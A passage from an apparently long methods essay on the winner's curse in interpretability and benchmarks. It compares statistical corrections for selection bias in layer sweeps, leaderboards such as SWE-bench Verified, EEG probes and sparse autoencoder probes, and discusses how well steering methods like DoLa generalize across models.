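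BR-squared is not always so accurate. It tended to reduce the estimated effects of the confirmed psoriasis variants slightly too much, and those of the nine that failed to replicate too little. The comparison partly explains this, because sorting variants by whether they replicated favors follow-up estimates that are high by chance in one group and low by chance in the other.

### A comparison on genetic data

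*Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023) compares methods that need only published effects and standard errors. It includes a new version of the bootstrap, which adds random error to each published effect, ranks the genetic variants again, and measures how far the effect now at each rank exceeds its published value. A smooth curve fitted to these differences gives the corrections. Another method, FIQT, adjusts the p-values to control the false discovery rate and then converts them back into z-scores.

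In simulations with a million variants, the bootstrap reduced the typical error in the significant effects by an average of 15%. Conditional likelihood often did worse than no correction. Forde and colleagues then used real data on body mass index (BMI), height and type 2 diabetes from UK Biobank, a large British health study. For each trait, they split the participants into two halves of about 166,000 people, corrected the significant effects from one half, and compared the corrected values with the other half's estimates. They then swapped the halves, which gave six tests. The table shows the estimated mean squared error for four of them, in units of 0.00001.

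| Correction | BMI, first half | BMI, second half | Height, first half | Height, second half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 148 | 142 | 206 |
| Conditional likelihood (average of two versions) | 108 | 103 | 355 | 303 |
| Empirical Bayes with a shape constraint | 33 | 58 | 116 | 141 |
| Bootstrap | 33 | 57 | 111 | 148 |
| FIQT | 39 | 56 | 115 | 149 |

The bootstrap did best on these four, with an average improvement of about 40%. Over all six tests, two versions of empirical Bayes did best, improving on the uncorrected estimates by more than 29%. The bootstrap, FIQT and the better versions of empirical Bayes differ only slightly, and Forde and colleagues do not name a best method.

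Conditional likelihood did badly because it overcorrects effects just above the cutoff and adds variance. It shrinks a real effect that only just passes nearly as drastically as a fluke, even when results for thousands of other variants suggest that real effects are common. It did better in *Correcting "winner's curse" in odds ratios from genomewide association findings* (2010), which applied a conditional correction to findings on four cancers and two types of diabetes. The corrected effects agreed fairly well with later replications, but it is easier to agree with replications better than the raw estimates do than to outperform the other corrections.

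The two diabetes tests gave different results. In one, every correction increased the error. Only 31 variants had passed the threshold, and they were so closely linked that they amounted to about two independent findings. By chance, 29 of the 31 showed larger effects in the other half of the data. Forde and colleagues estimate that empirical Bayes, the bootstrap and FIQT need at least 30 independent significant findings to be reliable. A sweep over the layers of one model will rarely provide that many, because neighbouring layers largely repeat each other. The ranking of methods in genetics may therefore not hold for steering or probing.

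### Language-model leaderboards

A leaderboard picks the best of many models, much as a sweep picks the best of many layers. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) adapts the bootstrap to leaderboards. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a test in which AI systems try to fix 500 real software problems. In a February 2026 snapshot, two models tied for first at 79.2%, out of 173 listed. Each combination of a language model and its supporting software was counted as a separate model.

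The method has four steps:

1. Draw $m$ of the $N$ tasks at random, with replacement, and rank all the models on them.
2. Take the model in first place and subtract its score on all $N$ tasks from its score on the drawn ones.
3. Repeat this $B$ times and average the differences.
4. Multiply the average by $\sqrt{m/N}$.

In symbols, the correction for position $k$ is

$$\hat b(k) = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}} \times \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[\hat\tau^{(b)}_{k(b)} - \hat\tau_{k(b)}\right]$$

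where $k(b)$ is the model that comes $k$th in resample $b$, $\hat\tau^{(b)}$ is a model's score in that resample, and $\hat\tau$ is its score on the full benchmark. Each draw uses the same tasks for every model, which preserves the correlation between their errors, just as using the same shuffle at every layer does in a max-statistic test.

Xu and colleagues set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, which is 268 tasks out of 500. An ordinary bootstrap would draw 500 tasks, but it underestimates the effect of luck when models are nearly tied. If two models are equally good, one will still lead by chance in the real data, and the bootstrap treats that lead as a true difference. Drawing fewer tasks adds noise, so the accidental lead matters less and the lead changes between models more often. The factor $\sqrt{m/N}$ scales the result down to match the smaller error of the full benchmark.

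On SWE-bench Verified, the correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. Because two models share the top score, Xu and colleagues average the corrections for the first two positions and subtract 0.90 points from each model's score, which lowers it from 79.2% to 78.3%. Though small relative to the score, this adjustment is larger than the typical gain over the previous record. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.90 points. Those seven improvements may still be real, because luck had inflated the previous records too.

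Across 14 benchmarks, the correction for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Top score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench (real users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 |
| Tau2 Airline (customer service) | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 |
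| LiveBench (following instructions) | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 |

The largest corrections are for the benchmarks with only 50 tasks, which is also the number of prompts in the imagined team's sweep. Tau2 Airline needed a three-point correction even though the comparison included only seven models.

#### Checking the correction

Xu and colleagues tested the correction by splitting each benchmark's tasks into two random halves. They ranked the models and computed the correction on one half, then compared the results with the same models' scores on the other. They did this 200 times per benchmark, averaged the errors for each benchmark, and then averaged the absolute values of those 14 results. By this measure, the winner's score was off by 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after it. These errors are larger than those on the full leaderboards because each ranking used only half the tasks.

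The correction's effect varied widely around this average. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction tasks, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, a reduction of only 59%. On Tau2 Airline, the correction overshot, turning an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59.

They also compared four corrections in a simulation modelled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew each model's true score. The figures are for the winner, in points.

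| Correction | Average overstatement left | Typical error of a single estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated splitting of the tasks | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes removed only about a fifth of the bias, probably because the 173 models differ widely. Their overall spread makes the differences look mostly real, even though the order of the few nearly tied models at the top depends on luck. The same could happen in a sweep where most layers do nothing and several middle layers work about equally well.

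No method reduced the typical error much. The best correction removed 85% of the average overstatement but lowered the typical error only from 1.97 points to 1.55, because a score from a limited set of tasks is still noisy.

### When correction makes the estimate worse

If one candidate is clearly better than the rest, it wins regardless of luck, so there is almost no selection bias to remove. Xu and colleagues illustrate this with two models whose true scores on 500 tasks are 50% and 60%. The winner's score is too high by less than 0.01 points on average, but their correction subtracts 0.18 points. When the true scores are 50% and 50.5%, the winner's score is too high by 1.23 points on average, and the correction reduces this error to 0.22 points.

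Drawing fewer tasks at a time makes the method overcorrect even more. In the case with a clear winner, drawing 41 tasks instead of 268 raises the average correction from 0.18 points to 0.82. The worse model often comes first by chance in these small draws but rarely does on the full 500 tasks, so the method subtracts for luck that did not affect the real result.

The correction also increased the error on two of the 14 real benchmarks in the split-half check, from 0.22 to 0.41 points on one and from 0.24 to 0.61 on the other. Each had a leader that came first in at least 94% of resamples. The second benchmark is a pooled version of LiveBench, and its correction depends heavily on how many tasks each draw contains, rising from 0.12 points at the usual setting to 2.58 at the most aggressive one tested. Nobody has a general rule for choosing this number, so a researcher could select a convenient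 correction as easily as a convenient layer. Xu and colleagues avoided this by fixing their setting before looking at the outcomes.

Berman and colleagues reached similar conclusions from simulated experiments with two treatments and between 20 and 100 participants. When the treatments were equally good, bootstraps with very small resamples pushed the winner's estimate below its true value. When the treatments differed by 0.8 standard deviations, the uncorrected estimate was usually the best choice. No method was best in every case. When the treatments were nearly tied, repeatedly choosing the winner on one half of the data and measuring it on the other was best at removing bias, but it gave noisier estimates.

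The extra noise from the correction may widen the estimate's confidence interval so much that a team can no longer tell whether a new steering vector beats the one it already uses. The correction also doesn't help the team pick a better vector, because the same candidate still ranks first after subtracting the bootstrap's estimate of luck.

The team can't know for certain whether its top-scoring layer is clearly the best, because it sees only the measured gap, but it can resample the prompts and check how often the same layer wins. If one layer wins nearly every time, the raw score is probably close to the truth, but if the winner often changes, some correction is likely to help. Publishing the raw score, the corrected score and the correction rule lets readers judge for themselves.

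### Unrecorded trials and unmeasured models

All of these corrections depend on an accurate account of the search. Suppose a team sweeps 32 layers with each of three prompts, tests each combination on 50 questions, and publishes only the sweep with the highest score. If every combination has a true success rate of 60% and the errors are independent, the best of the 96 scores is too high by about 17 percentage points on average. A reader who corrects for the 32 published layers would remove about 14 of those points. The other 3 would remain because the reader cannot tell from the published scores that the team discarded 64 others.

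Conditional likelihood has the same weakness when a team tries several metrics until one passes the cutoff, because the formula allows for only one attempt. Xu and colleagues note that, on leaderboards, selective reporting and repeated submissions can add bias that their method doesn't cover. Contamination, where a model has already seen the test tasks during training, can also add such bias.

A correction for luck also can't estimate the effect in a model that nobody measured. Even a perfect correction would reduce the imagined team's 24 points only to 17, the true effect in the seventh model, while the average across models is 6. Xu and colleagues likewise treat the set of models on a leaderboard as fixed. Their 78.3% is an estimate of how the two leading systems would do on more tasks of the same kind, and it would not change if the next system to enter were far better or far worse.

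## Choosing a layer on one dataset and reporting it on another

A team that can still run its model doesn't have to estimate how much luck inflated its best score. It can measure the winning setting again on examples that played no part in choosing it. This takes three separate sets of examples, one for each step:

1. Build the probe or steering vector at every layer on the training set.
2. Try every layer and strength on the validation set and keep the best combination.
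3. Freeze that combination, run it once on the test set, and report the result.

If $G(L,\alpha)$ is the measured effect at layer $L$ and strength $\alpha$, then

$$(\hat L, \hat\alpha) = \arg\max_{L,\,\alpha}\ G_{\text{val}}(L,\alpha), \qquad \text{reported effect} = G_{\text{test}}(\hat L, \hat\alpha)$$

Luck on the validation questions doesn't carry over to the test questions, so the reported effect is right on average for the setting the team chose. A small validation set may lead the team to choose a mediocre layer, but it can't inflate the reported effect. The imagined team used the same 50 questions for steps 2 and 3 and published an effect of 24 points. With a separate test set, it would have reported about 17.

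Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) used this split in *Sweep Less, Steer More* for five behaviours in three models. They built each vector from 300 questions, chose among 22 layers and five strengths on 50 others, and reported the result on a further 50. At least one choice did poorly on the test questions. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of their selection rules picked a layer for increasing sycophancy, but the sycophancy score on the test questions fell from 0.86 to 0.82. That is a difference of two questions, which could easily be chance with such a small test set.

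They also found a way to shrink the search. At each layer, they measured how well the training examples separate along the steering direction:

$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

where $P^+$ and $P^-$ are the positions along that direction of examples with and without the behaviour. This uses no validation data. Trying only the three layers with the highest $d'$ cut the search from 110 combinations to 15 and kept a median of 97% of the improvement that the full search found. The single highest layer kept 83%. A shorter search also leaves less room for luck, which helps a team with too few examples for a separate test set.

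Raj, whose average steering gain barely changed between validation and test, also required the chosen strength to keep the drop in the model's scores on three general benchmarks within a limit, and checked this on new questions too. The procedure did not allow another search after a failure. With a limit of one percentage point, 23 of 24 settings still changed the behaviour on the test set, but only nine stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 44 of 55 settings stayed within it. Settings that barely pass a limit have often passed partly by luck. Raj adds that the strict limit may also fail harmless settings, because the test used cautious confidence bounds and a finite number of questions.

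### How information leaks between the last two steps

The split fails if the validation and test sets share something that affects which layer scores best. The most obvious case is shared questions, as in Panickssery and colleagues' layer sweep. Near-copies cause a similar problem. If a dataset has ten versions of each scenario and the team divides them at random, many test questions will have a near-copy in the validation set. The team can prevent this by putting all versions of a scenario in the same set.

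Shared templates are harder to notice. Suppose all the questions use the same wording around their content, and each layer happens to do slightly better or worse with that wording than with others. A layer's validation error then has a template part, with standard deviation $s_t$, and a question part, with standard deviation $s_q$. Choosing the best of $K$ equally good layers favours luck of both kinds. New questions remove the question part, but the template part returns. By the same arithmetic that Hu and Tang used to split a winner's lead, the test score is still too high by

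$$\kappa(K)\,\frac{s_t^2}{\sqrt{s_t^2 + s_q^2}}$$

compared with the layer's average over all wordings. With 32 layers, 50 validation questions ($s_q$ of 6.9 points) and an $s_t$ of 3 points, about 2.5 points of inflation remain. Extra test questions don't reduce this. Extra validation questions increase it, to about 5 points with 500 of them, because template luck then decides more of the ranking. Only new templates can reveal it.

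### A search over 1,089 locations in Mistral-7B

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested new templates and new data separately in a large search. The study asks whether Mistral-7B arranges demographic groups internally in the way that their real opinions differ. It covers 169 groups, each defined by two attributes, such as Asian and Hindu, or aged 18 to 29 and Democrat. For each pair of groups, Robbani computed how far apart their answers were in surveys by the Pew Research Center, and how far apart the model's activations were when it read a description of each group. The score of a location is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances:

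$$\rho_\ell = \text{Spearman}\left(\{D^{\text{real}}_{ij}\},\ \{D^{\ell}_{ij}\}\right)$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the groups and $\ell$ is the location. The 1,089 locations were 33 readings of the model's main activations, 32 outputs of its feed-forward blocks, and 1,024 attention heads, 32 small parallel units in each layer that carry information between tokens.

The best of 1,024 heads can score high by chance alone. Robbani shuffled the group labels 2,000 times and kept the highest score among the heads each time, as a max-statistic test requires. The 95th percentile of these chance maxima lay between 0.34 and 0.46, depending on the attributes. The maxima under the true labels all exceeded it, so they reflected a real signal, but chance still contributed to their size.

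Robbani measured that luck by choosing the head on half of the groups and scoring it on the other half, over 200 random splits. Robbani also measured it by choosing the head with three prompt templates and scoring the head with a fourth.

| Attributes | Selected maximum | On new groups (median) | On a new template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and party | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Education and income | 0.68 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
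| Religion and party | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Race and party | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Race and ideology | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Race and religion | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.32 |

The scores fell by about 0.13 on average. Neither check fully separates choosing from reporting, because one tests new groups with the same templates and the other tests a new template with the same groups. Both may also slightly underestimate the score of the head that won with all the data. Choosing a head from half of the groups is less reliable, and a score from one template is noisier than the average of four that produced the selected maximum.

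Race and religion had the weakest result. The selected head's score of 0.45 fell by 29% on a new template and by 53% on new groups, and the choice of head was close to random. No head won more than 22 of the 200 splits, whereas one head won 87 for religion and party. The best head's score also ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 depending on the template. An unstable choice matters little if most candidates are good, but only 5% of heads scored above 0.3 for race and religion, compared with at least 84% for the two strongest pairs of attributes. The max-statistic test still gave a p-value of 0.0155, so some head probably carries real information about these groups, but the data aren't enough to identify it reliably.

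Held-out scores also make comparisons fairer, because picking the best of 1,024 heads leaves more room for luck than picking the best of 33 readings of the main activations. For age and party, the raw scores were 0.74 for the heads and 0.51 for the main activations. When Robbani put both through the same selection, with a slightly stricter version of the template check, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.39, which narrowed the gap. The heads kept a clear lead in five of the six types, but led by only 0.03 for education and income.

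Robbani then tested a single head, number 16 in layer 11, on all six types, and it scored between 0.33 and 0.67. This avoids choosing the best head separately for each type. But Robbani had noticed this head because it kept appearing in the top-ten lists from the same data, so some selection remains, as Robbani acknowledges.

### The direct measurement in EEG models

The most direct measurement of the error comes from models trained on EEG, recordings of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp, rather than from language models. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026) tested six models on three datasets, using a trained version of each model and an untrained one with random weights, which makes 36 cases. In each case they fitted a probe at every internal stage and compared two ways of reporting the best stage. The lenient way reports the highest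 test score. The strict way picks the stage with the highest validation score and reports that stage's test score.

Choosing the layer on one dataset and measuring its score on another lowered the reported peak by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. Grouping the results by dataset shows where the error came from.

| Dataset | Test recordings | Average drop | Largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
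| Alzheimer's disease | 159, from four people | 0.075 | 0.191 |
| Imagined movement, four kinds | 1,152, from two people | 0.016 | 0.042 |
| Imagined movement, two kinds | 2,600 | 0.011 | 0.041 |

About three quarters of the total drop comes from the smallest dataset. In the largest, the training and test recordings also come from the same people, so a stage that suits those people does well on both.

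The drop isn't purely luck. It can never be negative, because no stage can beat the highest test score, and it combines two things:

$$\text{drop} = (\theta_t - \theta_v) + (e_t - e_v)$$

Here $t$ is the stage with the best test score, $v$ is the stage chosen on validation, $\theta$ is a stage's true score and $e$ is its error on the test set. If the two sets are alike and equally large, choosing on either one gives equally good stages on average, so $\theta_t - \theta_v$ averages zero. The error $e_v$ also averages zero, so the average drop is the average of $e_t$, which is the winner's curse. If the sets differ in size or contain different people, part of the drop can be a real loss from choosing a worse stage.

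The choice of rule also changed conclusions. Researchers often report that a middle layer holds more information than the final one. In nine of the 36 cases, this seemed true when Jeon and colleagues chose the stage on the test set, but the final stage came out ahead by more than 0.01 when they chose on validation data. For the LuMamba model on the Alzheimer's data, the middle stage's lead of 0.006 became a deficit of 0.139.

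In 11 cases, five of them in untrained networks, a middle stage still scored highest. The largest lead, 0.202, was in a model that Jeon and colleagues had built themselves. The untrained version of this model had a lead of 0.183, so the advantage came mostly from the design rather than training. The team had also evaluated successive designs of this model on the same movement dataset, so its result isn't fully held out.

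Jeon and colleagues call the study exploratory because they adopted the validation rule after seeing their first results. The error may not be the same size in language models, where researchers can usually collect more test examples than four people provide, but the same mechanism should apply because it depends only on picking the highest of several noisy scores.

### Testing whether a new tool helps

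A new method can benefit from selection in the same way as a new layer. If a team adds ten versions of a new probe to its comparison and reports the best test score, the method gets ten more chances to score well by luck. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) avoids this with a test called the "quiver of arrows". The arrows are the methods available to someone who needs a probe, and the test measures whether adding another method helps.

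Let $P$ be the existing methods and $S$ the new ones. For each task, the researcher picks the method with the best validation score, once from $P$ alone and once from $P$ and $S$ together. The value of the new tool is the difference between the two winners' test scores:

$$\Delta = \text{test}(m') - \text{test}(m), \qquad m = \arg\max_{P}\ \text{val}, \qquad m' = \arg\max_{P\,\cup\,S}\ \text{val}$$

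If no new method wins on validation, $\Delta$ is zero. If one wins by luck, it will tend to score worse on the test set than the method it displaced, making $\Delta$ negative. On average, a useless tool can therefore lower the result but not raise it.

Kantamneni and colleagues applied this to probes that read a sparse autoencoder's features instead of the raw activations. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks, on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mostly in Google's Gemma 2 9B. With plenty of balanced training data, an autoencoder probe scored best in validation on 14 tasks, but adding these probes to the five methods slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected the features to help more when data were scarce or one class was rare. In those settings, autoencoder probes scored best in validation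 on more tasks, up to 40, but adding them still did not improve the average test score.

Their own split had a small leak, because they used test scores averaged over the tasks to choose which autoencoders to use and how many features to read. This favours the autoencoders, so it can't explain why the autoencoders failed to help. The researchers also ran the comparison at layer 20 because the ordinary probes did best there, which may have slightly favoured the probes.

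A team at Anthropic had reported a better result in 2024, with autoencoder probes slightly outperforming ordinary ones on a single dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues think the dataset may have been one of the few where these probes do better, but they also tested another explanation. The Anthropic team had combined information from all the tokens in a text, using a method that suits autoencoder features better than raw activations. When Kantamneni and colleagues did something similar on 60 tasks, the autoencoder probes' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% after they gave the ordinary probes a better way of combining tokens.

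Gallifant and colleagues (2025) also reported an advantage for autoencoder probes, on datasets related to safety. Their probes used features from many tokens, each reduced to on or off, but they compared these probes only with ordinary ones that read a single token. Kantamneni and colleagues tried reducing features to on or off and found no significant benefit. Held-out data can't correct for a weak baseline, because the baseline is just as weak on the test set.

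### When the error is small

Layer selection doesn't always inflate results much. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) trained probes to predict where a language model makes poor next-token predictions, beyond what the model's confidence reveals. Carmichael first swept the layers with one random initialization of the probe, then tested the best few layers with seven new initializations and reported the layer with the highest average.

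Across 12 models, the test score differed from the validation score by an average of 4.3%. The largest gap was in Qwen2.5 1.5B, where the score fell from 0.275 to 0.236. Carmichael attributes this gap to using only three random starts on the test set. The test score was lower in nine of the 12 models, as the winner's curse would predict, but chance alone would produce nine or more about 7% of the time. The 4.3% is an average of gap sizes regardless of direction, so it includes ordinary noise as well as any inflation.

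The layer profiles were also smooth, and the scores of the top three layers differed by less than 0.015 in every model. If the true scores are equal, luck decides which layer wins, but the nearly equal measured scores suggest that the layers did not have large separate errors. Such errors would make the measured scores jump around even where the true scores were flat. An error shared by all the layers would leave the profile smooth, so the separate test set is still necessary.

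Errors are small only when the measurements are precise. Carmichael trained probes on hundreds of thousands of tokens. Raj had at most 300 validation questions per behaviour, but measured how much steering changed the probability of an answer to the same question, which is much less noisy than counting successes. Even so, results for individual settings differed by an average of 0.019 between validation and test. Robbani's weakest result is based on about 30 groups, and the largest EEG errors are based on four people. Adding more text from the same four people wouldn't have helped much.

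### What held-out examples leave untested

Testing on new questions from the same source doesn't show whether a result holds for other kinds of question. Raj built sycophancy vectors from questions about either politics or language research and tested them on the other subject, keeping the layers and strengths fixed. In the nine cases with a clear gain on the original subject, a median of 46.5% of that gain remained on the other subject. Strengths that stayed within three points on the protected benchmarks lowered the models' scores by an average of 10 points on mathematics problems, which Raj hadn't used in the selection.

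Kantamneni and colleagues found the cause of one such failure. A single autoencoder feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences, with a score of 0.99 on held-out sentences. Its score fell to 0.64 on French translations because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. Robbani scored locations while the model processed only a description of a group. When the model was answering a survey question, the match with real opinions weakened in five of the six types.

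A split can also fail when researchers calculate the final score from a model of the data instead of measuring it. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows this for policies such as assigning refugees to cities. Nobody can observe how a refugee would have fared in another city, so researchers fit a model to predict employment, choose the assignments with the best predictions, and often estimate the benefit with another fitted model. Even if the second model is fitted to separate data, it can make the same errors as the first.

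Their simplest example has one setting, $t$, between 0 and 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to a peak at $t_0$ and then drops to zero at $t = 1$. An analyst who fits a single straight line through the origin gets

$$\hat f(t) = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2}\,t$$

where $y_{\max}$ is the height of the peak. The line always rises, so the analyst picks $t = 1$. If the peak is at 0.9, the line predicts 95% of the best possible outcome, and the true outcome is zero. A second sample gives the same line and confirms the prediction. In a realistic simulation of refugee placement, where no policy could beat random assignment, the standard method reported gains of about 60%.

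Steering strength can follow a similar curve, since the effect may grow until the text breaks down. A team can avoid the simplest form of the problem by running every chosen setting on real test prompts, but this may not be enough if a language model judges the replies. Bajwa and Poesio's judge gave a near-perfect score to fairly incoherent replies, and new prompts would probably not have lowered that score.

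Held-out prompts also cannot show what happens in another language model. In Mistral-7B, the head that did well on all six of Robbani's attribute types was head 16 in layer 11. When Robbani repeated the search in Qwen3-8B, the closest equivalent was head 9 in layer 33.

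## What success in one model shows about other models

Held-out questions would correct the imagined team's 24 points to 17, but that is still the effect in one model, and the team's title is about language models. The case against reading the result as general runs like this:

1. The team measured a large effect in model A.
2. It chose A because the effect was large there.
3. The true effect differs from one model to another.
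4. So the effect in A overstates what to expect in a new model.

The argument depends on the models responding differently and on the team having chosen A for its results. If every model responds equally, it doesn't matter which one the team features. If the team picked A without looking at the results, A's true effect is as likely to be below average as above it. The argument also assumes that the new model comes from the same pool as the ones the team tried.

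### One search, three different answers

Suppose the true effect of a steering method averages μ = 5 points across models, with a between-model spread of τ = 10. A team measures ten models, each with a standard error of s = 5, and reports the best. It fixed the layer and strength in advance, so there is only one score per model. If both the true effects and the errors follow normal distributions, the measured scores have a variance of $\tau^2 + s^2$, and the expected best score is

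$$\mu + \kappa(10)\sqrt{\tau^2+s^2} = 5 + 1.54 \times \sqrt{125} \approx 22.2$$

The winner leads the average by 17.2 points. Hu and Tang's split between real gain and luck applies to models as well as to instructions, so the real share of this lead is $\tau^2/(\tau^2+s^2) = 100/125$, or 80%. A retest of the same model on new prompts should therefore give

$$5 + 0.8 \times 17.2 \approx 18.8$$

Models outside the search show an average effect of 5 points, because nobody selected them for a large true effect or a favorable measurement error. The published figure is 17.2 points higher. Measurement error accounts for 3.4 of those points, and the selected model's unusually large true effect accounts for the other 13.8.

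More prompts per model reduce $s$ but leave $\tau$ alone.

| Prompts per model | Standard error | Published | Same model, retested | New model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original number | 5 | 22.2 | 18.8 | 5 |
| Four times as many | 2.5 | 20.9 | 19.9 | 5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 5 |

The first gap closes, while the second grows from 13.8 points to 15.4. With less noise, the team gets better at finding the most unusual model.

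With an average effect of 5 and a spread of 10 across models, the method backfires in about 31% of them, and only about 8% respond as strongly as the winner does on retest.

A reader who sees only the published score of 22 points can't tell how well the effect will generalize to other models. If all ten models had the same true effect of 14.5 points, the expected best score would also be 22.2. A retest of the best-scoring model would then average 14.5, and so would a test of a new model. When true effects differ widely between models, the best-scoring model does better on retest, but its result is least informative about other models.

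### When nobody chose the model for its result

If a team picked model A for convenience, its result avoids the upward bias but is still an uncertain guide to other models. With τ = 10, the true effect in a single model picked without looking at results typically differs from the average by about 10 points, and the team can't tell in which direction.

Convenience can also introduce bias. Allcott's *Site Selection Bias in Program Evaluation* studies an American energy-saving programme that ran 111 randomised trials covering 8.6 million households. Predictions from the first ten sites substantially overstated the effect in the next 101, even with detailed household data. Nobody had picked the ten sites for their results, but utilities in more environmentalist areas were more likely to adopt the programme, and their customers responded more. Utilities also started with the customers who used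 the most energy, so the effect fell as the programme expanded. Ten replications did not remove the bias because all ten sites were among the more responsive.

With language models, the bias can also make a method look weaker than it is. This would happen if the method worked best in large models but everyone tested it on small ones.

Selection bias can also arise when a team picks a model for convenience and then adjusts its method until it works on that model. The adjusted method may not work on other models. This may have happened with the methods that *Steering off Course* examines, which their inventors had tested on only a handful of models.

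### "Steering off Course"

Da Silva and colleagues tested three methods on models from 14 families, ranging from 1.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters. They tested DoLa on ten models, and function vectors and task vectors on up to 36.

#### DoLa

DoLa tries to make a model more factual without adding a vector to its activations. It relies on the logit lens, a technique that converts a middle layer's activations directly into probabilities for the next token, using the matrix that the model normally applies only at the end. At each step, DoLa finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from the final layer's, and scores each plausible token $x$ by how much its probability has grown between the two:

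$$\log\frac{q_{\text{final}}(x)}{q_{\text{early}}(x)}$$

The idea is that the later layers gradually add factual knowledge, so a true answer should gain more probability than a merely plausible one.

DoLa's inventors reported results only for the Llama 1 family. Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on two tests. In TruthfulQA, the model has to pick the correct answer to questions that people often get wrong, and in FACTOR, it has to pick the true continuation of a news text. The figures are the percentages of correct answers without and with DoLa.

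| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26 → 32 | 58 → 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 29 → 29 | 72 → 73 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23 → 26 | 51 → 48 |
| Mistral v0.1 7B | 32 → 32 | 76 → 76 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39 → 37 | 69 → 68 |
| OLMo 7B | 25 → 25 | 67 → 67 |
| Llama 2 70B | 37 → 34 | 83 → 82 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35 → 35 | 85 → 86 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44 → 39 | 82 → 82 |

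The average change across the ten models is −0.1 points on TruthfulQA and +0.2 on FACTOR. The study's more detailed results differ from this summary for a few models. For Qwen 2 7B, they show a rise on TruthfulQA from 35.5% to 37.3% instead of a fall. With those figures, the average change is +0.4, which is still close to zero. These numbers are also biased in DoLa's favour, because Da Silva and colleagues chose the range of layers and the probability cutoff that worked best for each model on the same questions.

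Llama 1, the model family DoLa's inventors used, gained most on both tests. Picking one of the ten models at random would select the top one 10% of the time, so this could be a coincidence. The inventors may instead have shaped DoLa around Llama 1, or DoLa may work better on older models. Llama 1 and Pythia, the only two with a clear gain on TruthfulQA, are the oldest of the ten, and Da Silva and colleagues speculate that newer models differ because developers train them on far more text. Ten models are too few to determine which explanation is right.

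Part of the original gain wasn't real even in Llama 1. DoLa's inventors had reported a rise from 41% to 64% on a version of TruthfulQA with several correct answers, but they had added up raw token scores without first converting them to probabilities. The raw scores were all positive, so longer answers got higher totals, and correct answers in TruthfulQA are often the longest. With proper probabilities, the model reached only 52%. Da Silva and colleagues then reproduced the bias without DoLa by adding a constant to every token's score, which raised plain Llama 1 to about 62%. This casts doubt on the first premise, because the original team had partly measured the length of the answers, a mistake that new questions of the same kind wouldn't have exposed.

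In several other models, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers stay low through most layers and then jump at the same layer, so comparing the final layer with an early one does little to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Da Silva and colleagues wondered whether a second stage of training on better text causes this, but in OLMo, the one model they could check, the pattern appeared early in the first stage.

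#### Function vectors and task vectors

The other two methods are meant to replace the examples in a prompt. Given five pairs such as "hot, cold" and "tall, short", a model can usually name the opposite of a new word. A task vector is the activation pattern that such examples produce at one layer, which researchers substitute for the activations of a prompt without examples. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few attention heads, and researchers add it to the activations rather than replacing them. With either method, the model should then perform the task as if the prompt had included the examples.

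Da Silva and colleagues tried 11 tasks, including opposites, past tenses, capital cities and translation. They divided each score by the same model's accuracy with five real examples, so that models weak at a task aren't penalised for it. The table shows the share of model-task pairs that reached each fraction of five-example accuracy.

| Method | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vectors, default settings | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
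| Function vectors, after a search | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vectors | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

These figures are also generous. The search covered every layer, eight numbers of attention heads and eight strengths, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. For each model and task, the study kept the combination that scored best on a test set of 50 word pairs, so some of the rise from 20% to 52% in the share of model-task pairs reaching the 90% mark must be luck. Even the default settings used the best layer for each model-task pair. The search wasn't exhaustive, so better settings may exist, but the method failed in many models even with this favorable selection.

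The settings that worked also differed between models. On the capital-city task, using two of the 448 attention heads in GPT-J, a model studied closely in the original work on function vectors, gave nearly the best result. In Mistral v0.3 7B, the method had little effect with fewer than 128 heads, and the score kept rising until 512, half of the total. A default number of heads based on GPT-J would therefore make the method look useless in Mistral.

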